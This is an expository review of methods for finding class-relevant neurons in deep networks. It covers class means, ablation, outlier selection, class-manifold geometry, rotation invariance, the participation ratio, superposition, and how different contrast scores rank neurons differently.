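# Identifying class-relevant neurons in deep networks by outlier selection

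## Class-relevant neurons and what a principled selection requires

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A deep network does this by passing the picture through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. Anyone with the trained network's weights can run a picture through it and read every intermediate number. Researchers want to know whether a few of the thousands of units that produce these numbers account for a particular label, such as "ski resort", and if so, which ones. Many methods score every unit for its link to the class and keep those whose scores stand out. Such a procedure may find something true about the network, but it may also return a short list whatever the network is like. The main difficulty of the subject is telling these two cases apart.

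### Neurons, activations and class means

A neuron is one scalar unit of a layer. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation on that input. Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in *Neuron Interpretation*. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is negative, so its activation is 0.

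In convolutional networks, a common design for images, each unit slides one filter over the whole picture and produces a map of values rather than a single number. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for the whole map (a channel) and others for one position in it. Researchers studying class-relevant neurons usually treat each channel as a neuron and average its map over positions to get one activation per image.

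The recurring example in this literature comes from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). They studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three others, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each counted as one neuron.

A neuron's class mean is its average activation over the images of one class. Computing it for every neuron and every class fills a table with one row per neuron and one column per class, which for that layer of VGG-16 means 186,880 entries. Most selection methods start from this table or from something close to it. With invented numbers, a corner of one could look like this:

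| Neuron | ski resort | hangar | kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| D | 1003 | 996 | 1001 |

Neuron A looks like a ski-resort neuron and B like a hangar neuron. C's activation barely differs between the classes. D's activation is very large for every class, which causes problems later.

Averaging a neuron's activation over a class can hide differences within the class. *NeuCEPT* (2022) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception-v3 that activates on one group of goldfish pictures but not on another. It is not among the most active neurons for goldfish, so selecting by activation would miss it, even though it marks a real difference in how the network processes the class. Some methods avoid means, for this or other reasons. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron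 Selectivity*, start from the images that activate a neuron most strongly and find the smallest number of classes that account for most of that activation.

### Four claims about one neuron

Take a neuron in VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues matched to snow. Someone who calls it "responsible" for the class ski resort could mean any of these:

- It is selective: it responds more to ski resorts than to other scenes.
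- The class is decodable from it: an observer who saw only this neuron's activation could tell ski resorts from other scenes better than by guessing.
- The network needs it: without it, the network recognises ski resorts less well.
- It suffices: with this neuron working and its neighbours switched off, the network still recognises ski resorts.

The first two claims need only recordings of activations. Decodability can be surprisingly high for a single neuron. Bau and colleagues found a neuron that tracks airplanes, although no training label named airplanes. A threshold on its activation separated airplane pictures from others with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

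Testing the other two claims requires an intervention. Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with zero, its average over many inputs or another value, and measuring how the output changes. Zero is the simplest choice, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that it can cause disruptions that never occur when the network runs normally, which makes results noisy.

Feucht and Bau read the experiment as showing that removing the snow neuron alone lowers ski-resort accuracy by 9–10%. Bau and colleagues then removed neurons in groups. The intact network scored 81.4% at telling ski resorts from everything else, where chance is 50%. It scored 64.0% without the four most important neurons and 53.5% without the top 20, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead switched off the layer's other 492 neurons, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%. So the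 20 neurons are close to necessary and close to sufficient for this class, at least within their layer. The snow neuron contributes but is neither on its own.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. These strict definitions are all-or-nothing, but measurements come in degrees, so each study has to say how large a drop in the behaviour counts as disappearance.

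A class-selective neuron satisfies the first claim, whereas a class-relevant neuron is one the network uses to recognise the class. Only an intervention can support the second description. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain this using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has associations on the lowest rung and effects of interventions on the next. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. In practice, some of the four claims can be true of a neuron while others are false.

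A class can be decoded from neurons that have little influence on a model's decisions, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in language models that accept sound. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, they had such models judge from a recording whether a speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. For each class, they picked the 0.5% of neurons whose firing rates differed most between the two groups. In three of the five models that qualified for the analysis, ablating some of these sets shifted the decisions far more than ablating random sets of the same size. Yet a simple linear readout trained to predict the diagnosis from neuron activations did about as well with random neurons as with the selected ones. Information about the class was so widely spread that almost any reasonably large set of neurons would have met a criterion based on decodability.

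A set of neurons can also be sufficient to change a model's verdict without being necessary for its accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines a detector of machine-written text built on the language model BERT. The detector uses the activations of 9,216 neurons, and a sparse fit selected between 53 and 92 of them. Copying donor activations into the selected neurons flipped the verdict on human-written texts at 10 to 16 times the rate for random neurons. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, which is within noise of the random baseline for most of the text generators tested. The other neurons carried enough duplicate information to make up for the loss.

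A group of neurons can be necessary for a behaviour even when no single member is. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that favour a word starting with a vowel after "an". They measured damage by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation, which is zero when the predictions don't change. Ablating all six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four others that are active on most text, and ablating the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave 0.053. But ablating any one of the six alone did almost nothing. A method that ablates neurons one at a time and ranks them by damage would probably have missed all six.

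### Three meanings of "outlier"

Outlier selection keeps the neurons whose score for a class is far from most other neurons' scores. If 500 of 512 neurons have nearly the same class mean for ski resorts as for other scenes, and the other 12 have a much higher mean for ski resorts, those 12 are the outliers. In work on neural networks, "outlier" also refers to two other things, both of which can distort a search for class-relevant neurons.

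One of them covers neurons with very large activations on every input, like neuron D in the table above. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a toy example in which one coordinate stays near 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Researchers first described such "massive activations" in large language models, but *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also reports them in ordinary image classifiers. Selecting by raw class mean would put neuron D at the top of the list for every class. A difference of means is also unreliable without some correction for scale. D's gap of 7 between ski resort and hangar is nearly as large as A's gap of 8.5, although it is less than 1% of D's activation.

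The confusion is worse because the network depends on these neurons. When Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the four largest activations in a small vision transformer (an image classifier built from the same parts as a language model), accuracy fell from 71.88% to 59.38%, whereas zeroing four random ones left it at 71.72%. Earlier work that they cite found that setting massive activations to their average, instead of zero, changes almost nothing, so the activations seem to act as constants that later layers rely on. A neuron of this kind can therefore pass a crude ablation test for any class. One safeguard is to record the loss of accuracy for each class as well as overall, as *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) does.

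*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares the two kinds directly. Switching off 28 neurons of a language model, chosen because their influence differed most between a target task and random text, cut performance by 17.8%. Switching off 28 neurons with high average influence on all text had almost no effect, and neither did switching off 28 random ones. This suggests that selection should score the difference between inputs. It does not quite contradict Fahradyan and colleagues, since average influence is a different measure from activation size.

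*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) uses "outlier" in the remaining sense, for a neuron whose concept is unlike those of the other neurons in its layer. For each neuron, the method collects inputs that activate it strongly and records the average response of every neuron in the layer to those inputs. These averages form the neuron's profile. The distance between two neurons depends on the angle between their profiles, and a standard outlier detector uses these distances to identify the outliers. In one version, the network itself generates the inputs by optimisation, so that version needs no dataset.

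Neurons that stand apart in this way often respond to things nobody wanted the network to learn, such as watermarks on photographs, though Bykov and colleagues report that some respond to unusual but legitimate concepts. DORA's measure does not use class labels. In a layer with many neurons for dog faces, each could have an extreme score for some breed, yet none would be odd by this measure. A watermark neuron might be very odd but only weakly related to the class under study, if at all.

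### What the lists are for

The most obvious use of class-relevant neurons is explanation. The four neurons that matter most for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which is at least a sensible account of how a network could recognise one.

Class-relevant neurons can help with debugging when they show that a classifier bases its decision on the wrong features. *DiG-IN* (2023) examines a neuron tied to the class "fiddler crab". Raising the neuron's activation in a generated picture added sand to the background and left the crab almost unchanged, yet the classifier's confidence changed dramatically. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, also list controlling a model's output and building smaller models as uses.

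Others want to delete a class from a trained network by disabling the class's neurons. The deletion may not last. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that language models can recover a concept after losing the neurons for it. Class-relevant neurons can also be used to flag unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture that the network labels "ski resort" while the usual ski-resort neurons stay inactive.

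These uses do not all require the same evidence. Detecting unfamiliar inputs could work with neurons that are merely selective for a class. Deleting a class requires finding the neurons that are necessary for recognising it, because removing neurons that are only sufficient could leave the class fully recognisable through duplicates.

### Four tests of a principled selection

A selection is principled if someone can state and check its score, cut-off, geometric premise and causal claim. A method can pass some of these four tests and fail others.

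The score has to estimate a stated quantity. Joshi and colleagues borrow the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. It is easy to measure something else by accident. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined the common practice of ranking neurons with a probe (a small classifier trained to read a model's activations) and then judging the ranking by the same probe's accuracy on the top neurons. They mixed probes and rankings across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In many of them, one type of probe did better with a random ranking, or even a worst-first ranking, than another did with its own best-first ranking. The accuracy therefore reflected the probe as much as the neurons. They also tried ranking neurons only by differences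 between class means. This ranking was unremarkable by probe accuracy, but the model used the neurons it picked more than those picked by either probe-based ranking.

The cut-off has to control a stated error. A rule such as "keep the top 0.5%" selects neurons in any network, even one with random weights. Zhao and colleagues used this rule to select 24 sets of neurons, and only seven of them beat random sets in later ablation tests. They acknowledged this and treated the selection as a source of candidates. They controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive, but for whole sets rather than individual neurons. *NeuCEPT* aims for a guarantee on the share of selected neurons that belong in the selection.

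Picking neurons makes sense only if the class manifold, the cloud of points that all inputs of the class occupy in a layer's activation space, differs from the other classes along a few neurons' axes. This premise also needs checking, because the manifold might instead differ along a direction that mixes hundreds of neurons. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that several neurons can represent one concept and that one neuron can react to several unrelated concepts, which casts doubt on this premise. Durrani and colleagues found many different subsets of neurons carrying the same linguistic information within one language model, in which case no unique set of neurons exists for a property. A ranking can't reveal this problem, because some neuron always comes first, even when the class is spread almost evenly over all 512 neurons.

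Finally, the causal prediction has to hold on new data, against matched controls. If the selected neurons matter for ski resorts, ablating them should impair recognition of ski resorts in pictures that weren't used for the selection, and should do so more than ablating comparable neurons. Bau and colleagues ranked neurons on training images and measured the damage on held-out ones. Their main comparison was with the least important neurons, which is a weaker test than comparing with a random set that has the same typical activation. Zhao and colleagues, who selected and tested on different speakers, used stricter controls. They compared each set with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. For the eight sets with the largest effects, they drew 20 more random sets, matched for how often and how strongly the neurons fired, and six of the eight passed this second comparison.

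## Class manifolds and when they single out neurons

A layer with N neurons has an activation space with N axes, and each picture is one point in it. The points for all pictures of dogs form a class manifold, which is spread out because the pictures differ in pose, size and lighting. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, work out how the shape of a class manifold affects how well a linear readout can tell dogs from cats. A linear readout draws a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one class on each side. The last layer of an image classifier is a linear readout.

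Whether a few neurons carry a class depends on how its manifold lies relative to the axes, as well as on its shape.

### Measuring a class manifold

The centre of a class manifold is roughly the list of its class means, one per neuron. The other measures build on what Chung and colleagues call anchor points. When a hyperplane separates one group of classes from the rest with the widest possible margin, its position depends on at most one point per class, called the anchor point. This point lies in the class manifold or in the region between the manifold's points, and it moves when the other classes change. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) shows a "vase" manifold with one anchor point against "head cabbage" and a different one against "birdhouse". The part of a class that matters for recognition therefore depends on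 which other classes the network has to distinguish it from.

The radius R measures how far the anchor points scatter around the centre, relative to the distance between centres. The dimension D measures how many directions they scatter in. The correlation between centres is the average absolute cosine between pairs of centres. It is near 1 when the centres all point the same way from the origin and 0 when they are perpendicular.

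Manifold capacity combines these properties into one number. *Neural population geometry* (2021) defines it as the critical number of linearly separable class manifolds per neuron. If the capacity is α, a hyperplane can almost always divide up to αN classes into two randomly chosen groups, and almost never more than that. Three simple cases give a feel for the scale, here with 2,048 neurons:

- Each class is a single point. The capacity is 2, so the layer can handle 4,096 classes.
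- Each class fills an entire flat subspace of D dimensions. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane must then also be perpendicular to every direction in which any class varies, or one class would fall on both sides. P classes use up PD dimensions. In the N − PD that remain, each class is a single point again, so P = 2(N − PD), which gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). With D = 20, the layer can handle about 100 classes.
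- The classes have no structure, because someone has assigned the images to them at random. With M images per class, the capacity is 2/M. With 1,000 images each, the layer can handle about four classes.

Real classes fall in between. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) approximates their capacity as α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the manifolds' radius and D is their dimension. Capacity increases as the manifolds get smaller or vary in fewer directions.

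### How the geometry changes across layers

Cohen and colleagues measured these quantities in AlexNet and VGG-16, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs, using 50 classes at a time. For the images that AlexNet scored highest in each class, the average dimension fell from above 80 in early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. The dimension rose in some intermediate layers before it fell. Capacity at the pixels was about what random groups of images would give, and in the last layers it was about ten times that baseline.

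Putting the rounded figures into the approximation above gives a capacity of 0.019 for D = 80 and R = 1.4, and 0.128 for D = 20 and R = 0.8, a nearly sevenfold rise. The drop in dimension alone would raise capacity fourfold, to 59% of the final value. This agrees fairly well with a test by Cohen and colleagues, who replaced the manifolds with balls of the measured dimension but kept the radius at its pixel-layer value. In the last layers, the balls had 55% of the full capacity.

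Training accounts for most of this improvement. The same architecture with random weights barely improved the geometry, and correlations between centres fell across the layers only in the trained network. Individual operations often had opposing effects. ReLU usually reduced radii and correlations between centres but raised dimensions, while pooling (keeping the largest activation in each small patch) reduced radii and dimensions but usually raised correlations. VGG-16 showed much the same pattern as AlexNet but ended with higher capacity.

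More recent work suggests that trained networks do not always have compact classes. Chou and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG-11 in regimes ranging from "rich" learning, where the hidden layers adapt to the task, to "lazy" learning, where accuracy rises although the weights hardly change. Capacity rose with the richness of the learning. A lazily trained layer is close to a set of random features, so there is little reason to expect class-specific neurons in it, even if the network classifies well.

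A smaller dimension is not always better. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) varied architectures and training settings and found networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar classes but very different performance on new ones. Lower dimension on the familiar classes predicted worse performance on the new ones, as did lower "utility", another geometric measure. Anyone who relies on the shape of the class manifolds therefore has to measure it in their own network, because accuracy does not determine it.

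The shape also varies within a single manifold. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) argue from information theory that learning to categorise should stretch a layer's activation space near the boundary between classes and compress it well inside each class. They illustrate this with networks trained on artificial data and on handwritten digits. Their analysis gives the most discriminating direction at each point, so the direction that best separates a 4 from a 9 may differ from one 4 to another. A single list of neurons for the whole class averages over these differences.

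*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that the dimension of activations in language models rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle-to-deep ones and then declines. It estimates dimension with TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, since these are closer together in higher dimensions. The estimates pool all inputs, so they describe the whole layer rather than any one class.

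Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model work through nested true-or-false expressions in writing. They grouped its activations by whether a given sub-expression was true. The capacity for that grouping rose sharply just before the model wrote the answer to the sub-expression, fell right after, and rose again, less strongly, when the model needed the answer for a later step. A trained linear classifier could read the answer from the activations throughout, even long after the capacity had dropped. Neurons selected at one word may therefore reflect an active computation, while neurons selected a few words later may reflect only a trace of it.

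### The argument from manifolds to neurons

Anyone who looks for a class in a few outlying neurons relies on something like this argument:

1. Classes occupy separate, low-dimensional regions of a layer's activation space.
2. The directions that separate those regions are axis-aligned, meaning each is concentrated on a few neurons.
3. So a few neurons carry each class.

Premise 1 has good support, at least in the later layers of trained image classifiers. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) argues that it holds because images of the same kind of object share their structure, and a gradual change of pose shifts the activations gradually. But the conclusion also needs premise 2, which does not follow from premise 1.

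To see why, take a layer whose activations x feed into a linear readout with weights W, so that a picture's scores are Wx. For any rotation matrix Q, replace x with Qx and W with WQᵀ. The scores are now WQᵀQx, which equals Wx because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Rotation also preserves all distances and angles, so the radii, the dimensions and the correlations between centres are unchanged.

A rotation does change the coordinates. Suppose that in a layer of four neurons, the centres of two classes differ by 10 on one neuron and by 0 on the other three. A suitable rotation turns this gap from (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which still has length 10. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the same kind of rotation leaves a gap of about 0.22 on every neuron. If the activations within each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the largest gap on any single neuron falls from ten standard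 deviations to less than a quarter of one. A linear readout that adds up all 2,048 small differences still separates the classes as well as before.

Capacity cannot reveal the difference either. In one definition, which Chou and colleagues use in the 2025 paper, capacity depends on how many dimensions are needed to keep the manifolds separable when they are projected onto random subspaces. These subspaces are chosen without regard to individual neurons, so the result is the same before and after rotation. High capacity is therefore evidence for premise 1, but not for or against premise 2.

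The term "axis alignment" can be confusing here. Chou and colleagues use it for a measure that *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains as how parallel the directions of variation are across classes. Two manifolds can be perfectly aligned in that sense even if neither varies along any neuron's axis.

Low-dimensional activity that spreads over many neurons is common in brains. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) review several examples, including the motor cortex, in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They add that a few measurements are enough to decode such activity. This may be why Zhao and colleagues could read a diagnosis from random neurons about as well as from selected ones.

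### Counting the neurons in a direction

The participation ratio gives a way to check premise 2. For a direction w with one coordinate per neuron, it is the sum of the squared coordinates, squared, divided by the sum of their fourth powers:

PR = (Σ wᵢ²)² / Σ wᵢ⁴

If k neurons have coordinates of size a and the rest have zero, the ratio is (ka²)²/(ka⁴) = k, so it acts as an effective count of neurons. A random direction in a layer of n neurons has a ratio of about (n + 2)/3, or 683 for 2,048 neurons. The 3 comes from the normal distribution, whose average fourth power is three times the square of its variance.

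| Direction in a layer of 2,048 neurons | Participation ratio | Share of squared length on the largest neuron | Share on the top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal on five neurons, zero elsewhere | 5 | 20% | 100% |
| Half on five neurons, half spread evenly over the rest | 20 | 10% | 50% |
| Random | about 683 | about 0.6% | under 3% |
| Equal on all neurons | 2,048 | 0.05% | 0.24% |

The five largest coordinates of the random direction are several times the typical size, so a researcher using a careless cut-off could mistake those neurons for a finding. But together they make up under 3% of the squared length, and removing them would barely change the direction. The largest coordinate makes up more than 1% of the squared length in only about one in eighty random directions.

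The second row of the table shows that the ratio can be high even when much of the squared length is spread over many small coordinates. The ratio is 20, but half of the squared length lies outside the five main neurons, and a linear readout can use all of that half. The small coordinates barely affect the ratio because fourth powers give great weight to the large ones. The share of squared length on the top few neurons is therefore worth reporting alongside the ratio.

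The ratio also depends on the units in which each neuron's activation is measured. In the invented table of class means for neurons A to D, the gap between ski resort and hangar is 8.5 on A, −7.7 on B, 0.2 on C and 7 on D. The ratio is about 2.9 because D counts almost fully toward it, even though D's activation is close to 1,000 for every class. Dividing each neuron's activation by its usual spread would change the ratio, and whether to do so has nothing to do with rotation.

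Researchers, including Chun and colleagues, also use the name "participation ratio" for a different quantity. They apply the formula to the variances of the activations along their principal directions to count how many directions the activations vary in. Rotation does not change that number. A class could vary along a single line, with a ratio of 1 in this sense, while the line itself had a ratio of 683 over the neurons.

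### Why neuron axes might be special

The rotation argument shows that premise 2 needs its own evidence. The premise could still be true, because training may not leave networks in an arbitrary rotation.

The most obvious reason is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the axes. It turns the activations (4, −3), a vector of length 5, into (4, 0), a vector of length 4. But if we first rotate the vector onto the first axis, giving (5, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged. Rotating the inputs to a ReLU and correcting the weights afterwards therefore generally produces a different network. Researchers say that such an operation gives the layer a privileged basis, a set of directions that the architecture distinguishes from all others.

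ReLU also makes activations non-negative, which further restricts the geometry. The dot product of two class centres is a sum with one term per neuron. Since no term can be negative, the sum is zero only when every term is zero. Two exactly perpendicular centres would therefore share no active neurons, and each class would have neurons of its own. Cohen and colleagues found that trained networks reduce correlations between centres, which brings them closer to this case, but lower correlations do not necessarily give each class a short list of neurons. Two classes that each use a random tenth of the neurons equally have a cosine of only about 0.1, yet in a layer of 2,048 neurons each class uses about 205.

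Experiments also provide evidence that activations line up with a privileged basis. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, measures this alignment by rotating a cone through a full circle in the plane containing each pair of basis directions and recording the share of activation vectors inside the cone. The share peaks as the cone passes each basis direction if the vectors cluster around those directions, and stays flat otherwise.

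Bird's main example is a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from the activations of a hidden layer. It works on images of handwritten digits and has 24 neurons in that layer. Bird built activation functions that single out directions other than the neurons' axes, so that he could distinguish alignment with those directions from alignment with the axes. Before training, almost no vectors fell inside the cone. After training, the share inside it rose and fell in step with the directions that the activation function singled out. The share reached around 90% of the data in some planes and stayed near zero in many others. When the activation function favoured other directions, the vectors did not line up with the neurons' axes.

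This is fairly direct evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, since the alignment changed when Bird changed the function. In an ordinary network, where ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the favoured directions are the neurons' own axes, as premise 2 requires. Still, the experiments used small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce images rather than classify them. Bird also says that alignment over a whole dataset suggests, but does not establish, that single neurons stand for concepts. Establishing this requires repeating the measurement for each concept. He did so for some groups of inputs and reports a few "grandmother neurons", which each respond to one recognisable concept.

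### Superposition and neural collapse

The superposition hypothesis, by contrast, holds that natural data contain more useful features than a layer has neurons, so the network stores features along overlapping directions that each involve several neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons has only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, but two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the layer could store many thousands of features with little interference between any two.

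In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested whether some directions off the neuron axes are easier to interpret than the neurons, as the hypothesis predicts. They found candidate directions by clustering activation vectors from an early layer of 256 neurons in ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ten classes. For every neuron and every direction, they computed how similar the five images with the highest activation were to one another. These images were more similar for the directions than for the neurons.

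The result supports superposition, but it is weaker evidence about class-relevant neurons. Klindt and colleagues chose an early layer because their automatic score matched human judgements best there, but classes usually become easiest to separate in later layers. The advantage of directions over neurons was largest when they measured similarity by colour and smaller when they measured it by class label. People may also be able to interpret a direction that the network doesn't use.

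Superposition also does not necessarily prevent outlier selection from working. If there are more features than neurons, the features cannot all have a neuron to themselves, but each could still use only five neurons, in a different combination from the others. Outlier selection could then find the right neurons for a class, although the same neurons would also appear in the lists for other classes, and ablating them would do damage elsewhere.

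Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, is the clearest case of excellent class geometry that doesn't determine which neurons represent each class. Late in training, the activations within each class shrink towards the class mean until almost no variation remains. In the ideal form, the class means all have the same length and every pair forms the same angle once the overall average has been subtracted. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/9. Premise 1 then holds about as well as it can, since each class has become a single point. But the ideal form specifies only lengths and angles, so any rotation of the means satisfies it equally well. Each mean might lie along a few neurons or spread over all 2,048.

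The class means can still be rotated freely when activations are non-negative, as long as they share a positive offset on every neuron that is large enough to keep the activations from going below zero. Subtracting the overall average removes this offset and leaves the same ideal pattern. So someone who finds neural collapse in a network still has to check the participation ratios of the differences between class means.

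### Sparse activity and interpretable neurons

Whether activations are sparse depends on the choice of axes. A 2,048-dimensional activation vector with only five non-zero coordinates generally has 2,048 non-zero coordinates after a rotation. Cohen and colleagues expect ReLU to produce sparse activations, which is one more way ReLU favours the neuron axes.

Whether a sparse neuron is interpretable depends on where it is active on the data manifold (the set of points that natural inputs produce). A ReLU neuron divides the points of the previous layer with a hyperplane and is active on only one side. If natural inputs on the active side all come from one class, the neuron is selective for that class and easy to describe. Its behavior at points that no natural input reaches doesn't matter. For example, a neuron could respond only to dogs when shown photographs, yet also respond strongly to many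 kinds of noise.

A neuron that is rarely active can still respond to several classes, though. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, a neuron that is active on 1% of the images could be responding to every image in ten unrelated classes. Klindt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. They also found that sparse combinations of neurons could be more interpretable than the individual neurons, so the natural unit for some features may be a small group of neurons.

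Sparse units can also be too narrow. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a research post by an AI company, examines words in a language model that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore". These words form a curve in activation space, ordered by how well they rhyme. Goodfire also analysed the curve with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. More than twenty of those directions helped reconstruct the curve. Their automatic labels included "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and a label for legal terms such as "Petitioner", but none mentioned rhyme. Each direction was active on only a small piece of the curve, and the individual pieces did not reveal its overall structure. Selecting neurons for a class could fail in the same way if each neuron covered one variety of the class and a description of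 the top few missed what the varieties have in common.

### Editing along the manifold

Researchers who doubt premise 2 can intervene on a representation without choosing neurons. Goodfire gives an example using a model trained to predict the next picture of a car in a valley. The model's activations for different car positions lie along a curve. When Goodfire moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hill. When it moved an activation in a straight line between two points on the curve, the predicted picture became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

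Ablating a neuron is also a move in a straight line, parallel to that neuron's axis, and natural activations may never vary in that way. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose that edits should stay on the data manifold, because they will then do less damage to other information. They call this the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis. Their method erases a concept, such as a person's gender, from a set of activation vectors in repeated rounds:

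1. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours among unedited activations from natural inputs, and compute the few directions in which those neighbours vary most. These approximate the manifold near that point.
2. Train a small non-linear classifier to predict the concept, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. Keep only the part of this direction that lies along the local directions of the manifold, with more weight on those in which the neighbours vary more.
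3. Remove some of the vector's component along the result. The change can be no larger than a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

Each round recomputes the local directions at the vector's new position. Every eighth round, Avitan and colleagues also retrain the classifier, because removing the easiest trace of the concept can expose another. The procedure doesn't use the neuron axes, so it would work just as well in a rotated layer. It also doesn't produce a list of neurons, because the directions differ between inputs.

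Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings: three concepts in each of 13 language models, and 40 attributes of face photographs under two limits on how much other information an edit could destroy. Adding it to earlier erasure methods consistently made the concept harder for a new classifier to recover, with little harm to other attributes. This is good evidence that the manifold matters for clean edits, but weaker evidence about class-relevant neurons, because recovery by a classifier tests only whether a concept is decodable. The methods they compared against also edit whole activation vectors, so the experiments don't show how well ablating a well-chosen set of neurons would have worked.

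## Scoring each neuron for a class

A score summarises a neuron's recorded behaviour as one number per class, so that researchers can rank thousands of neurons. The common formulas look similar but can rank different neurons first. Four hypothetical neurons from a network that sorts pictures into classes A to D illustrate the difference. Each neuron's activation has the same spread around its mean in every class.

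| Neuron | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C | Mean for D | Standard deviation within a class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

### Contrast scores

Contrast scores compare a neuron's activation on one class with its activation on the others. Write μ_A for its mean on class A and μ_rest for the average of its other class means. Four contrast scores are common:

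- Difference of means: μ_A − μ_rest.
- Standardised difference: (μ_A − μ_rest)/s, where s is the standard deviation within a class. Statisticians know it as Cohen's d.
- Class selectivity index: (μ_A − μ_rest)/(μ_A + μ_rest). It has its origins in neuroscience and assumes that activations are not negative.
- Margin: μ_A minus the largest of the other class means.

For neuron 3, μ_rest is (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, so its difference is 4, its standardised difference is 4/1 = 4, and its selectivity index is 4/8 = 0.5. Its margin is 0 because class B has the same mean as class A.

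| Neuron | Raw mean for A | Difference | Standardised difference | Selectivity index | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Order, best first | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 3, 2, then 1 and 4 tied | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 2, then 1 and 4 tied, 3 |

No two columns put the neurons in the same order. Neuron 3 is first by difference and last by margin, and neuron 2 is first by margin and last by standardised difference.

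The difference of means depends on an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because ReLU(100x) = 100·ReLU(x). But if the neuron's class means were (1, 0, 0, 0), they become (100, 0, 0, 0), and its difference of means increases from 1 to 100. The margin also increases by a factor of 100. The standardised difference and the selectivity index don't change, since the factor cancels. A ranking by raw difference therefore depends partly on how training happened to split the scale between neighbouring layers.

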